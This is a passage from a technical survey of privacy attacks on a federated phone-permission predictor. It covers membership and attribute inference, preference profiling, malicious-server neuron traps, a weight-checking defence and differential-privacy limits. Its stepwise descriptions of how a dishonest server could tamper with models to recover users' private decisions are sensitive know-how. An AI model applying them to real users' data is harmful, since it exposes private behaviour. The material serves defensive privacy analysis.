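User membership may be easier to detect, because weak evidence from many records adds up. If an attacker had 100 independent decisions by one person, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, the combined ratio would be 1.05^100, or about 130. One person's decisions resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. A proper test would train shadow models with and without all of that person's records. Most of the tables that Pêra and colleagues used have one row per person, so their weak results are little evidence about this kind of attack.

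### Is membership a serious threat?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that researchers have overstated the danger. In his example, Alice wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. She knows a few facts about him, and she learns from an attack that a record with those facts was in the data. The record could belong to someone else who shares them, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. Only data covering the whole population would rule this out, and then Alice would know without an attack that Neil was included.

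Alice might still hope to learn something new about him, such as his income. But if several matching records show different incomes, she can't tell which is his. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences such as differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by ten or more percentage points, may often be unnecessary.

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and data set. They checked whether each attack works on a model that is accurate enough to use and does not overfit badly, whether at least 95% of the candidates it identifies as members really are members when one candidate in ten is, and whether it needs little computation. No attack met all these conditions. However, 24 of the 61 combinations lacked the information needed to assess overfitting. The researchers also rated any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding,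 which makes sense for a large image classifier but hardly for a network of 12,000 weights.

The argument about deniability applies well to the permission predictor, because its inputs are coarse and many people could have produced the same record. It is weaker for rare requests in a small group. It also sets a high bar by requiring near certainty, but an employer or partner may act on strong suspicion, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that less certain answers can still provide leads.

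Domingo-Ferrer allows for exceptions. If everyone in the training data has the same disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. He also accepts that attacks on general properties of a data set can expose an individual in federated learning when the client is a smartphone with only its owner's data, which is the setup in the permission system.

Gaucher and colleagues defend the study of membership inference without naming these papers. They too give the example of medical studies, where being in the patient group reveals the illness. They also argue that membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so it can be a warning sign of more serious problems such as the reconstruction of training data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) similarly treats the success of membership inference as a limit on the success of other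 attacks.

Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker who can infer a missing field better for training records than for other people's records can also infer membership. They found no proof of the reverse. So if a near-optimal membership test fails, the training records are probably safe from worse attacks on the same model. Even if the test succeeds, an attacker may be unable to recover any permission decision they did not already have.

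## Membership inference by parties that watch the training

Someone who has only the finished permission predictor can measure a candidate record's loss on just that version of the model. The server and the phones receive a new version each round, so they can follow the record's loss throughout training and check whether it changes as it would if a phone were training on that record.

Passive attackers infer membership while following the training protocol. Their messages look like everyone else's, so a server that checks the phones' updates for anything unusual will not notice them, as *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) points out.

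Two papers from 2019 started this line of research. Melis and colleagues showed that shared training can reveal facts about participants' data that are unrelated to the model's task. Nasr and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise members from almost everything a network computes about a record, including its loss, the output of every layer and the gradient for every weight. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez object in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) that this attack takes a great deal of computation and that the attacker must already have some of the private records. Many newer attacks track only one or two numbers per round.

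### A record's loss, round by round

In the earlier example, a user with a permissive profile refuses the fitness app's location request. An untrained model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. The model then learns that users with this profile usually allow such requests, so its loss on a refusal it has not trained on rises, say to 0.91. If the refusal is in the training data, the loss may also rise at first, but it then falls, say to 0.37, as the model starts to fit exceptions. This late fall is evidence of membership in addition to the final loss. The loss on the earlier maps request falls in much the same way whether or not a phone trains on it.

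In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers for up to 100 rounds. The average losses of members and non-members moved much further apart after round 60. On a table of purchases, Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez saw a similar gap in gradients grow with every round. They conclude that training over many rounds can increase the risk, but they did not repeat their attack with different numbers of rounds.

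Ten rounds do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, because each version of the model develops from the one before. Suppose members and non-members differ by d standard deviations in every round, and the measurements from any two rounds have a correlation of ρ. Averaging T rounds increases the difference to

d × √(T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ))

With d = 0.5 and ten rounds, the difference grows to 1.58 if the rounds are independent, but only to 0.55 if their correlation is 0.8. If the measurements are normally distributed, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would identify 6.6% of members in the first case and 0.6% in the second, compared with 0.5% from a single round. Watching the training therefore helps most when the shape of the curve differs between members and non-members, as it does for the refused fitness request.

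### Does the update point the way the record would push it?

An attacker who sees a phone's update can also check whether the weights moved in the direction that the candidate record would have pushed them. The attacker calculates the record's gradient g on the version of the model that the phone started from. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the attacker compares −g with the update u:

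cosine = (−g · u) / (|g| × |u|)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. Some attacks on large networks assume that the gradients of different records are nearly at right angles to one another. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), membership inference then becomes a test of whether the candidate's gradient is one of the components of the update.

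In a small model with few inputs, many records have the same gradient. In the earlier logistic regression example, the user refused 32 location requests, and all 32 have identical gradients because the model's only inputs are the three permissions. After one training step, the cosine between that gradient and the phone's update is 0.357. If the user had refused only 31, it would be 0.351. The cosine clearly shows that this person tends to refuse location requests, but it gives little evidence of whether a particular refusal was in the data.

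The actual permission predictor has eleven inputs, so fewer of its records coincide. Common requests will still have many near-duplicates on the same phone.

The update can show that a rare request was not in the training data. If the "medical" column is unchanged, the data included no requests from medical apps. Changed columns are weaker evidence that a particular request was included, because the changes in the columns for medical apps, location and Thursday may come from three different records.

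### From measurements to a decision

In their attack, which the server can carry out, Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez summarise each round in a single number, the length of the gradient for the network's last layer. This gradient is usually short when the model already predicts a record well.

1. In every round, the server trains a shadow model from the current shared model, using its own records, which resemble the target's data.
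2. It measures the gradient length for those records and for others that it kept out of the training.
3. After the last round, each record has a row of lengths, one per round. The server labels the rows "in" or "out" and fits a logistic regression to tell them apart.
4. It measures the candidate on each model that the target uploaded and feeds the resulting row into the logistic regression, which returns a probability of membership.

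A participating phone can use its own model and records in place of a separately trained shadow model, so it needs no extra training run. But it has to test the candidate record on the shared models, so a positive result does not show whose record it is.

A server that sees individual uploads may not need shadow models. FedMIA, one of the seven attacks that Bai and colleagues tested, measures the candidate record on the other clients' uploads to find the normal range for models that did not train on it. If the result for the target's upload is far outside that range over many rounds, FedMIA classifies the record as a member. With 93 phones, the server would get 92 comparison models per round without training any itself.

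### Results on images and tables

Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez tested their attack with three participants, each holding 10,000 records. One test ran for 10 rounds on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The other ran for 20 rounds on Purchase100, in which each row lists which of 600 products a customer bought and the model predicts one of 100 shopping styles.

| Data | Passive attacker | Accuracy | AUC | Members found | Non-members wrongly flagged |
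|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Server | 89% | 95% | 95% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | Participant | 73% | 78% | 80% | 34% |
| Purchase100 | Server | 71% | 73% | 94% | 53% |
| Purchase100 | Participant | 67% | 73% | 92% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members. It shows that the attack on purchases is weak. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, fewer than 2% of the candidates the server identified as members would be members.

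The server had a large advantage on images but almost none on purchases. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez suggest that simple tabular data leak less and that what leaks survives averaging. However, the two tests also differed in the type of network and the number of rounds, so the data may not be the only reason. The participant's results also depend on the small group, because it had to detect one record among the data of only two other participants, whereas a phone in the permission system would have to do so among the data of 92.

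The researchers also found a bug in the code of CS-MIA, an earlier attack that follows the model's confidence over the rounds. The code mixed up records between rounds. Their corrected version scored lower than the original paper had reported, but about as well as their own attack.

Bai and colleagues split CIFAR-100 evenly among ten clients and let the attackers use every tenth version of the model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the form of FedMIA that uses gradient alignment found 12.4% of members, and a simpler attack that tracks the average loss found 10.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the rates were 1.2% and 8.5% respectively. The CIFAR-100 model classified just 46% of new images correctly, which suggests it had memorised much of its training data. A predictor with two possible answers probably gives this kind of attack less information to use.

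Pêra and colleagues also tested federated training on tabular data, again with three participants. The attacker was an outsider who saw only the finished model's outputs. Most attacks did little better than guessing, and the federated neural network and logistic regression predicted better than the centrally trained versions. These results are reassuring about people who get hold of a finished model, but they do not cover the server or the phones.

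### Why unusual users stand out

Phones whose owners make typical privacy choices send similar updates. If an owner refuses what most people allow, the phone's update has to change the shared model more to fit that owner's data, and few other phones' updates change it in the same direction. That phone's update therefore differs most from the comparison models that FedMIA uses.

Bai and colleagues tested this by varying how unevenly image classes were split among clients. FedMIA's detection rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 12.6% with an even split to 76.0% with the most uneven one. But nine in ten of the non-members in these tests were other clients' images. If one client holds most of the bicycle pictures, an attack can score well by assigning every bicycle picture to that client, even if it can't distinguish the ones the client trained on from the rest.

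Uneven data do not always help the attacker. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), a passive attack on Texas100, a table of hospital records, was right 64.3% of the time with evenly divided data and 61.6% with uneven data.

Studies of motion sensors come closest to phone behaviour, because each client is one person with their own habits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, used five data sets with 8 to 36 people each. Their server kept one person's uploads and had some records whose owners it knew. It trained a classifier on the models' predictions for these records. The classifier then had to pick out that person's records when they were mixed with records from one or two other people.

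After several rounds, the classifier was right between 66% and 92% of the time, depending on the data and the model, against 50% for guessing. It was more accurate than after the first round in 31 of 40 combinations of data, model and settings, which is more direct evidence that watching several rounds helps. The shared models' accuracy on training and test data differed by less than four points, so the attack did not depend on large overfitting. The server made sure that its target took part in the first round, so it was not entirely passive.

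This attack identifies whose record it is, whether or not that person's phone trained on it. That could still do harm in the permission system. For example, if the server's operator obtained an app developer's log of refused requests with the names removed, the operator could identify the user by matching the log to the phones' uploads.

*Preliminary Results on Sensitive Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition*, by Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini, tested an attacker who had only the shared model. The study used recordings from 60 people who carried a phone in a trouser pocket, and a network with layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, fairly close in size to the permission predictor. The attack could generally tell who had taken part in the training from recordings of walking, but not from recordings of sitting, which everyone does in much the same way. It also worked with recordings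 that the model had not trained on.

The attacker in this study had real recordings from the participants, an assumption Presotto and colleagues call unrealistic. In the main test, the attack's classifier was also trained on data from the same people it later had to classify. It may have learned to recognise how each person walks, and might have done so even if the shared model had retained no information about them. Both motion studies support the idea that distinctive habits are easier to recognise, but neither shows that an attacker can detect a particular training record.

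### What sums and larger groups hide

With secure aggregation, the server sees about as much as a participating phone does. The attacks lose accuracy for different reasons.

| Evidence | Server sees each upload | Attacker sees only the sum or the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the candidate | Measured on a model that has just trained on one person's decisions | Measured on an average in which that person is one of 93 |
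| Gradient alignment | Compared with one person's update | Compared with a sum that includes everyone else's updates |
| Unchanged columns | Rule out records on a known phone | Rule out records only if no phone has any of that kind |
| Other clients' models | 92 comparison models per round | None, so the attacker has to train shadow models |

Arroyo Galende, Apellániz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Privacy*, give a formula for how much of one client's update remains visible in the sum. They divide the length of that client's update by the length of the total:

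visible share = 1 / √(1 + r² + 2rλ)

Here r is the length of everyone else's combined update divided by the length of the client's, and λ is the cosine of the angle between the two. If 93 updates of equal length point in unrelated directions, r is √92 and λ is 0, so the share is about 10%. If all 93 point the same way, r is 92 and λ is 1, and the share falls to about 1%. With 1,000 phones, the shares are about 3% and 0.1%.

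Larger groups therefore hide people best when the members resemble one another. The share also understates the risk for unusual users, because it measures only length. If only one user has medical apps, that user's update may be tiny compared with the total but still account for every change in the medical-app weights. Arroyo Galende and colleagues account for direction separately by testing whether the client's update improves the model's score on that client's own records.

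Profiles from hierarchical clustering also shrink the group that hides each person. Only a profile's members change the weights leading from its column, so for those weights the group is about 31 users in an average profile, instead of all 93.

### Applying the results to permission decisions

None of these experiments used permission decisions. With such data, a server should still gain an advantage from seeing individual uploads, because one decision is about 1/700 of an average phone's data but only about 1/65,000 of everyone's combined. People with unusual habits should also still be more exposed, at least to attacks that recognise a person.

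The detection rates from the image tests probably do not apply to the shared predictor, because they come from networks with many more weights, tasks with 10 or 100 possible answers, and groups of three or ten clients. The weak results on tabular data are a better guide to what another phone, or a server that sees only sums, could learn about an ordinary decision.

They are a poor guide to what a single upload reveals. The model on a phone has many more weights than decisions to learn from, so if it trains for long enough in each round, it can memorise many of those decisions before averaging dilutes the result. Balancing increases this memorisation by repeating a permissive user's few refusals, so the upload probably exposes the requests that this person wanted to block more than any others.

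## Attacks that recover the decisions themselves

A membership inference attack can only reveal whether a record the attacker already has in full was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows all but one field of a record and tries to recover the missing one. For permission decisions, the most sensitive field is usually the user's answer, though the user's location at the time can be sensitive too.

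### Trying every possible answer

Yeom and colleagues describe how to use a membership test to infer an attribute. The attacker fills in the record's missing attribute with each possible value, tests each version for membership, and keeps the values that pass. If several pass, the attacker picks the one most common in the population.

Suppose an attacker knows that a user with a permissive profile answered the fitness app's location request on that Thursday evening, but not how. The target model's log-odds for a refusal were 1.0. Shadow models trained with the refusal averaged 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that shadow models trained with an approval instead average −0.5, with the same spread. A refusal then explains the target's output better by a factor of

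e^((1.5² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.5²)) = e^4.42, or about 83

If people with this profile refuse one such request in ten, the odds of a refusal were 1 to 9 before the attack and are 83 to 9 after it, a probability of about 90%.

The attack gets harder as the number of possible values grows. Yeom and colleagues analyse an attacker who picks one value at random and tests only that. This attacker's advantage is the membership test's advantage divided by the number of possible values, so it is half as large for an unknown answer with two options and 1/168 as large for an unknown hour of the week. In their experiments on models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, trying all the values often worked much better.

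Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, got much worse results on classifiers, even badly overfitted ones. They proved that attribute inference cannot succeed unless the attacker can tell a training record from a copy with one field changed, and none of the five membership attacks they tried could do this reliably. Membership tests usually only have to separate training records from random other records, which tend to look quite different. Attribute inference attacks were better at finding a value close to the true one.

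An attacker trying to recover the exact hour of a request would face this problem, because two records that differ only in the hour are nearly the same. An unknown answer may be easier to recover. The model's probability for "deny" is one minus its probability for "allow", so the same record can have a very different loss depending on which answer it contains. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knows the answer the model was trained to predict, so their result does not settle this case.

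### What anyone could guess from statistics

An attacker who correctly infers that someone let a maps app see their location has achieved little, since a guess would almost always be right. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) examine how much, if anything, attackers gain from the model by comparing attribute inference with imputation, in which the attacker estimates the missing field from general statistics without using the model.

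One test used Texas hospital records, with ethnicity as the missing field. Always guessing "not Hispanic" was right 72% of the time. Three attacks that queried a model trained on the records were right only 58% to 64% of the time. A fourth attack reached 74% by combining the model's outputs with imputation, but imputation alone was also right 72% of the time.

Jayaraman and Evans then built an attack that uses the outputs of neurons inside the model. It finds the ten neurons whose outputs are most strongly related to the missing value and uses them to rank 10,000 patients. The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked patients were Hispanic. Choosing patients at random would give 28%.

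| Similar records the attacker has | Statistics alone | Neurons alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 49% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% |
| 50 | 24% | 47% |

The model therefore helps an attacker who has little other data. But it mostly reveals patterns in the population, which apply equally to people outside the training data. Removing the roughly 39 most exposed patients and retraining the model did not substantially reduce the risk.

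A permission predictor is designed to impute decisions. Anyone with the model can enter a request and a profile and get the likely answer, which was right 88% of the time in tests by Brandão and colleagues. A server that has inferred someone's profile could therefore guess most of their decisions, even if their phone never helped train the model. An attribute inference attack shows that taking part in training is risky only if it is more accurate than these guesses, or if it works better on participants than on everyone else.

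### The Preference Profiling Attack

The server can also look for a user's habits rather than individual records. *PPA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Preference Profiling Attack, which infers the most or least common class in a user's data, such as the product category a shop sells most. For this attack, the server needs each user's uploaded model in readable form and a small public data set covering all the classes.

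1. Before the federated training starts, the server trains shadow models on data sets with different mixes of classes. It uses them to fit a classifier that predicts the most common class from the measurements in the next two steps.
2. When a user uploads a model, the server makes a copy for each class and trains it a little further on examples of that class alone.
3. The server adds up how far the weights move in each copy. Zhou and colleagues call this total, divided by the learning rate, the model's sensitivity to the class. The user's most common class usually moves the weights least, because the model already fits it well, and the rarest class moves them most.
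4. The server compares these sensitivities with those of the averaged model the user received in the previous round, and gives the differences to the classifier. It accepts a prediction once several rounds in a row agree.

Ordinary averaging blurs these differences, so the server sends its target a special average of the target's own model and the models of a few users who have little data from the target's favourite class. Users would probably not notice this departure from normal federated averaging. On CIFAR-10 photographs, for instance, the model's accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 81.3%.

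| Data | Share of the user's most common class | Attack found that class |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 40% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 97% |
| Shop records | 35% | 78% |
| Facial expressions | 67.5% | 88% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time for the digits and photographs and 14% for the expressions. The abstract's higher figure of 98% for the photographs matches the classifier's accuracy on its own training data. In the shopping test, each "user" was a shop with 4,000 records, so the test provides little evidence about individual customers.

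The attack still found the most common facial expression 83% of the time with 100 users. Letting users train for 20 passes per round instead of one made almost no difference. The attack did worse when a user's two most common classes were nearly equal in size. With 20 public examples per class instead of 150, its success rate fell from 86% to 67.5%. Zhou and colleagues measured success mainly on the most common class, though the same method applies to the least common one.

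### Approvals and refusals as two classes

Nobody appears to have tried this attack on permission decisions, so this is an extrapolation. The two classes would be "allow" and "deny". The server would train a phone's model a little further on approvals, and separately on refusals, then compare how far the weights move in each case.

The bias-only model from earlier shows why this could work. For an owner who allowed 30% of requests, it learns to predict 0.3. One more training step on approvals has a gradient of size 0.7 (the gap between 0.3 and 1), and one on refusals has a gradient of size 0.3. The size of the refusal gradient equals the allow rate, so the server can read the rate directly from it.

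Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained nine classifiers on two classes of handwritten digits, in proportions from 1:9 to 9:1. The classifiers' sensitivity to each class changed linearly with that class's share of the training data.

In the system of Brandão and colleagues, balancing would again hide the overall rate, but the server could still test one permission at a time, for example with approved and refused location requests. At best, it would learn that someone usually refuses location requests, and it could already learn much the same from the gradients. It would not learn how the person answered a particular request. Secure aggregation would also block the attack.

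### Making one neuron respond to one record

Secure aggregation does not protect users from a server that builds an attack into the model it sends out. The attack relies on neurons that use ReLU, a common activation function. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A record that leaves the neuron at zero does not change the weights leading into it in that training step.

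A dishonest server can adjust some of the model's weights so that a chosen neuron responds to one target record and outputs zero for everything else. It tunes these weights on data similar to the users', then sends the altered model to the phones. If the neuron's weights come back changed, at least one phone has trained on the target record.

Adding up the updates doesn't hide this signal, just as it doesn't hide the changes from a lone user of medical apps. If the target record changes one of the neuron's weights by 0.004 on one phone and the other 92 phones don't change that weight, the sum is still 0.004. The sum doesn't reveal whose phone holds the record, but this doesn't stop an attacker who already knows whose record it is.

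*Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a ReLU-based attack that picked out one image among thousands with perfect accuracy after a single training step. Its occasional failures led the researchers to find duplicate images still in the data. A dishonest server can also try to reconstruct entire records. *ARES* (2026) describes such an attack, which works with large batches of data and does not need to change the network's architecture.

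Two of the three researchers who developed the federated permission predictor later tested a related attack on models trained with COP-MODE decisions. In *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning* (2025), Gomes, Mendes and Vilela assume that the server knows all of a record except one yes-or-no field, such as whether the user was at home, and compare two methods of inferring that field.

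The simpler method, MIA2AIA, uses two neurons, one tuned to the record with "yes" in the missing field and one to the record with "no". The attacker infers the missing value from whichever neuron's weights change. If both change, the attacker guesses the more common value.

The new method, AAI, needs only one neuron, which moves in one direction for "yes" and in the other for "no". It requires a different activation function, ELU, whose slope for an input x is

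1 if x is above zero, and a × eˣ otherwise

The server chooses a negative value for a. With a = −1, for example, the slope is 1 at x = 2, about −0.9 at x = −0.1, and almost zero at x = −10. The server tunes the neuron so that x is well above zero if the target's field is "yes", just below zero if it is "no", and far below zero for all other records. The sign of the neuron's gradient then reveals the target's answer.

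Both methods need a network with at least two hidden layers, and those layers must be large enough relative to the input. The original permission predictor has only one hidden layer, so neither method would work on it as published. This is weak protection, because the server's operator normally chooses the architecture.

These experiments recover the context of a decision, and AAI requires the decision, or a good estimate of it, as an input. A similar trap could in principle reveal the decision itself. The gradient that reaches a neuron from the output includes the factor p − y, the prediction minus the real answer, which is positive for a refusal and negative for an approval. If a neuron responded only to one known request, the server could infer the user's answer from the direction in which the neuron's weights moved. Gomes and colleagues did not test this.

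### Four fields from COP-MODE

The network in the COP-MODE tests had 53 input columns and hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons. It predicted about 77% of decisions correctly on both training and test data, so it showed little overfitting for an attacker to exploit. Each of the 93 participants was one client, and the server attacked after five normal rounds.

Gomes and colleagues attacked four fields: whether the requesting app was on display, whether it was a communication app, whether it was the weekend, and whether the user was at home. They repeated every experiment 32 times. Half of the target records were in the training data, and the two values of the missing field were equally common, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

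In both attacks, the right neuron responded to its target nearly 100% of the time. Other records set off the neurons less than 3.5% of the time.

The second measure was how well the server could infer the missing field from the changes it actually receives, which include the effects of every other record. Gomes and colleagues used an AUC restricted to false positive rates up to 25%. Guessing scores 50% on this measure too. AAI exceeded 70% for only a few fields. It scored about 70% for communication apps but only about 50% for whether the app was on display, although the neurons had the same false response rate for both.

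AAI also did little better on training records than on other records. The difference was statistically significant only for the weekend field, and it was small even there. On a data set of celebrity faces, by contrast, the attack scored around 80% or more for every field and above 90% for some when the faces were in the training data, but it did no better than guessing on other faces.

### Why a neuron that always responds reveals so little

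The nearly 100% figure shows that the target record triggers the trap when it passes through the network. But the server receives only the total change over a whole round of training and has to infer what caused it.

Even a low false response rate matters when there are many records. If 1% of the 65,261 answers in COP-MODE activated the neuron, about 650 records would contribute to the same total as the target. At 3.5%, nearly 2,300 would. Their effects can partly cancel out in AAI because some push the weights in opposite directions, but the target's own contribution is still hard to isolate.

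Many of these false responses come from near-duplicates. A neuron tuned to one person's request from a messaging app at home on a Tuesday evening will probably also respond to similar requests from that person or others. Gomes and colleagues suspect that the phones' balancing adds to the problem by repeating records similar to the targets, whether or not the targets themselves are in the training data. They also warn that this repetition may make some records easier to detect, and say this needs more research.

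The attack scored similarly on training records and other records, which suggests that much of what it inferred was imputation. If most records like the target come from communication apps, the neuron's total change will point to a communication app even when nobody trained on the target. In line with this, AAI tended to do better on fields that the rest of the record helps to predict, though the correlation was modest, at 33%.

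Balancing the targets also removes the advantage a real attacker would get from guessing the most common answer. In the full data, "at home" is the right answer for 83.5% of requests. To be useful against an ordinary participant, the attack would have to beat always guessing "home", and an AUC on balanced targets does not show whether it would.

For these four fields, the experiments give little evidence that taking part in training exposed people to much extra risk. They do not rule out a higher risk for rare requests, which have fewer near-duplicates to mask them. The results on faces show that the trap can work well when records are more distinctive.

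### Checking each neuron before training

The attack damages the permission predictor, which is no better than random guessing immediately afterwards. On the training data, the predictor recovered in fewer than three rounds after MIA2AIA but needed at least ten after AAI, and it recovered only partly on the test data. Phones can check a new model for this damage before training on it or sending anything back.

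The simplest check is whether the model suddenly performs worse on the phone's own decisions. Gomes and colleagues propose a more precise one, called WADM, which compares every neuron in the second hidden layer with its version from the previous round. The phone sorts the neuron's incoming weights into five ranges and calculates what share falls into each. It then measures how far the old shares P differ from the new shares Q:

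KL(P, Q) = P₁ ln(P₁/Q₁) + … + P₅ ln(P₅/Q₅)

It repeats the calculation with P and Q swapped and uses the smaller result. If that exceeds a threshold, the phone restores the neuron's old weights and continues training.

Suppose a neuron's shares were 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. After a normal round they might be 10%, 25%, 35%, 20% and 10%, a difference of about 0.009. If the server has tampered with the neuron, they might be 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, a difference of 0.72. Only the second change exceeds 0.156, a threshold that worked well on the COP-MODE models after five rounds.

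| What the phone checks | COP-MODE attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own data | Roughly 80% to 85% | About 8% of users |
| ROC AUC on its own data | About 90% | About 3% of users |
| Each neuron's weights (WADM) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% of neurons |

The false alarm rates use different units. In a layer of 128 neurons, a rate of 1% would mean resetting about one neuron by mistake per round. This does much less harm than a false alarm from the other two checks, which forces the phone to leave the training. The performance checks also missed more attacks on users for whom the predictor was already inaccurate, because its performance could not drop as far. Restoring the old weights reduced both attacks to roughly random guessing.

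Gomes and colleagues argue that differential privacy on the phones would not stop these attacks, which makes detection more important. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examines four attacks in which a server alters the model to reconstruct training data. It reports that clients can detect them effectively, which also supports checks by users' devices.

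WADM's near-perfect detection rate depends on a well-chosen threshold. Gomes and colleagues chose thresholds using the same attacks they were trying to detect, and have no general method for setting one. Honest weights change a great deal in the first few rounds, so a low threshold causes many false alarms then. Gomes and colleagues suggest starting with a high threshold and lowering it as the model settles, but a server could exploit the high threshold by attacking early. If the server tampered with the first model, the phones would have no honest weights to restore.

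The tests covered only attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that a server could make smaller changes to the weights, which might reveal less but would be harder to notice. The phones also have to run the check themselves. If the server's operator also supplies the phones' software, a dishonest operator could leave the check out.

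## How differential privacy limits what any attacker can infer

Differential privacy limits what any attack, known or unknown, can infer, but with a large privacy budget the limit can be too weak to give meaningful protection. Checking neurons catches only one kind of tampering, and secure aggregation blocks only attacks that need individual updates, so a new attack might get past both.

### From the definition to a limit on every test

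Suppose two data sets, D and D′, are identical except that D also contains one extra unit of data, such as all the decisions on Ana's phone. M is a training procedure with built-in randomness, so it can produce many different models from the same data. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of data sets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

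and the same inequality holds with D and D′ swapped.

Any membership test divides the possible outputs into those for which it answers "member" and the rest. Let S be the outputs that get the answer "member". The left side is then the test's true positive rate (TPR), and the probability on the right is its false positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states the limit in this form. The limit holds regardless of how the test works or how much computing power it uses, even if the attacker already knows every other user's decisions.

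Applying the swapped inequality to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − δ − FPR) / e^ε, and the lower of the two applies. The table uses a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | e^ε × FPR + δ | Highest possible TPR, knowing only ε and δ | Highest possible TPR with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 298% | 99.97% | 7.8% |

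At ε = 1, an attacker can find at most 2.7 times as many members as they would by guessing. At ε = 8, the first formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing, and the other lowers it only to 99.97%. A promise of ε = 8 without further details therefore does not rule out an attack that finds nearly every member.

The last column is lower because the pair (ε, δ) has to cover the worst procedure that satisfies it, and ordinary Gaussian noise reveals less than that procedure. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes such noise with a single number, μ. Detecting Ana's data is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number came from, when both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker has to set the threshold 3.09 above the centre of the "non-member" curve. With μ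 = 1.67, 7.8% of the "member" curve lies above that threshold.

The value 1.67 comes from a conversion table by Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. They want developers to report μ because values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ is a stronger guarantee than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵. A true positive rate of 7.8% is still 78 times the false positive rate, so ε = 8 leaves room for a useful attack under either calculation.

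The δ in the definition allows for rare failures. A procedure that published Ana's data in full with probability δ and otherwise revealed nothing about her would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Developers therefore usually set δ well below one divided by the number of users. A δ of 10⁻⁵ is small enough for 93 users but not for ten million.

Similar limits apply to attacks that recover missing fields or whole records. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same curve limits these attacks if we replace the false positive rate with the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the model. Suppose an attacker who knows the general patterns still has to guess among 168 equally likely hours of the week. The chance of success is 0.6% without the model, and with it at most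 1.2% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 8. For a yes-or-no field that the attacker would otherwise have a 50% chance of guessing correctly, the limits are 61% and 95%.

Differential privacy limits only the extra risk a person takes on by taking part in training. The model can still reveal things about people in general, including those whose phones never took part.

### One decision or one person

The privacy unit can be a single permission decision or everything on one phone. Guarantees for single records require less noise, and they suit a table with one row per person. But COP-MODE participants answered about 700 requests each, and many of those answers reflect the same habits.

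For Gaussian noise, μ for a group of k records is k times μ for one record (*Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling*, 2025). The next table starts from a strong guarantee for one decision (ε = 1, or μ = 0.27) and shows how the guarantee weakens for a user who contributed more decisions.

| Decisions by the same user | μ for all of them together | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
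|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 5 | 1.35 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 35% |
| 20 | 5.4 | 99% |
| 700 | 189 | 100% |

This is the worst case, in which all the decisions push the model in the same direction. But even if the pushes were at right angles, 700 of them would give a μ of √700 × 0.27, or about 7, and the limit would still be close to 100%. The noise would hide whether Ana refused a fitness app on one particular Thursday, but it would not necessarily hide that she refuses them every Thursday.

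Balancing increases the risk for permissive users. If a phone trains on each refusal nine times, removing one refusal from its data removes nine training examples. Unless the developers allow for this, the real μ for each refusal could be up to nine times the stated value.

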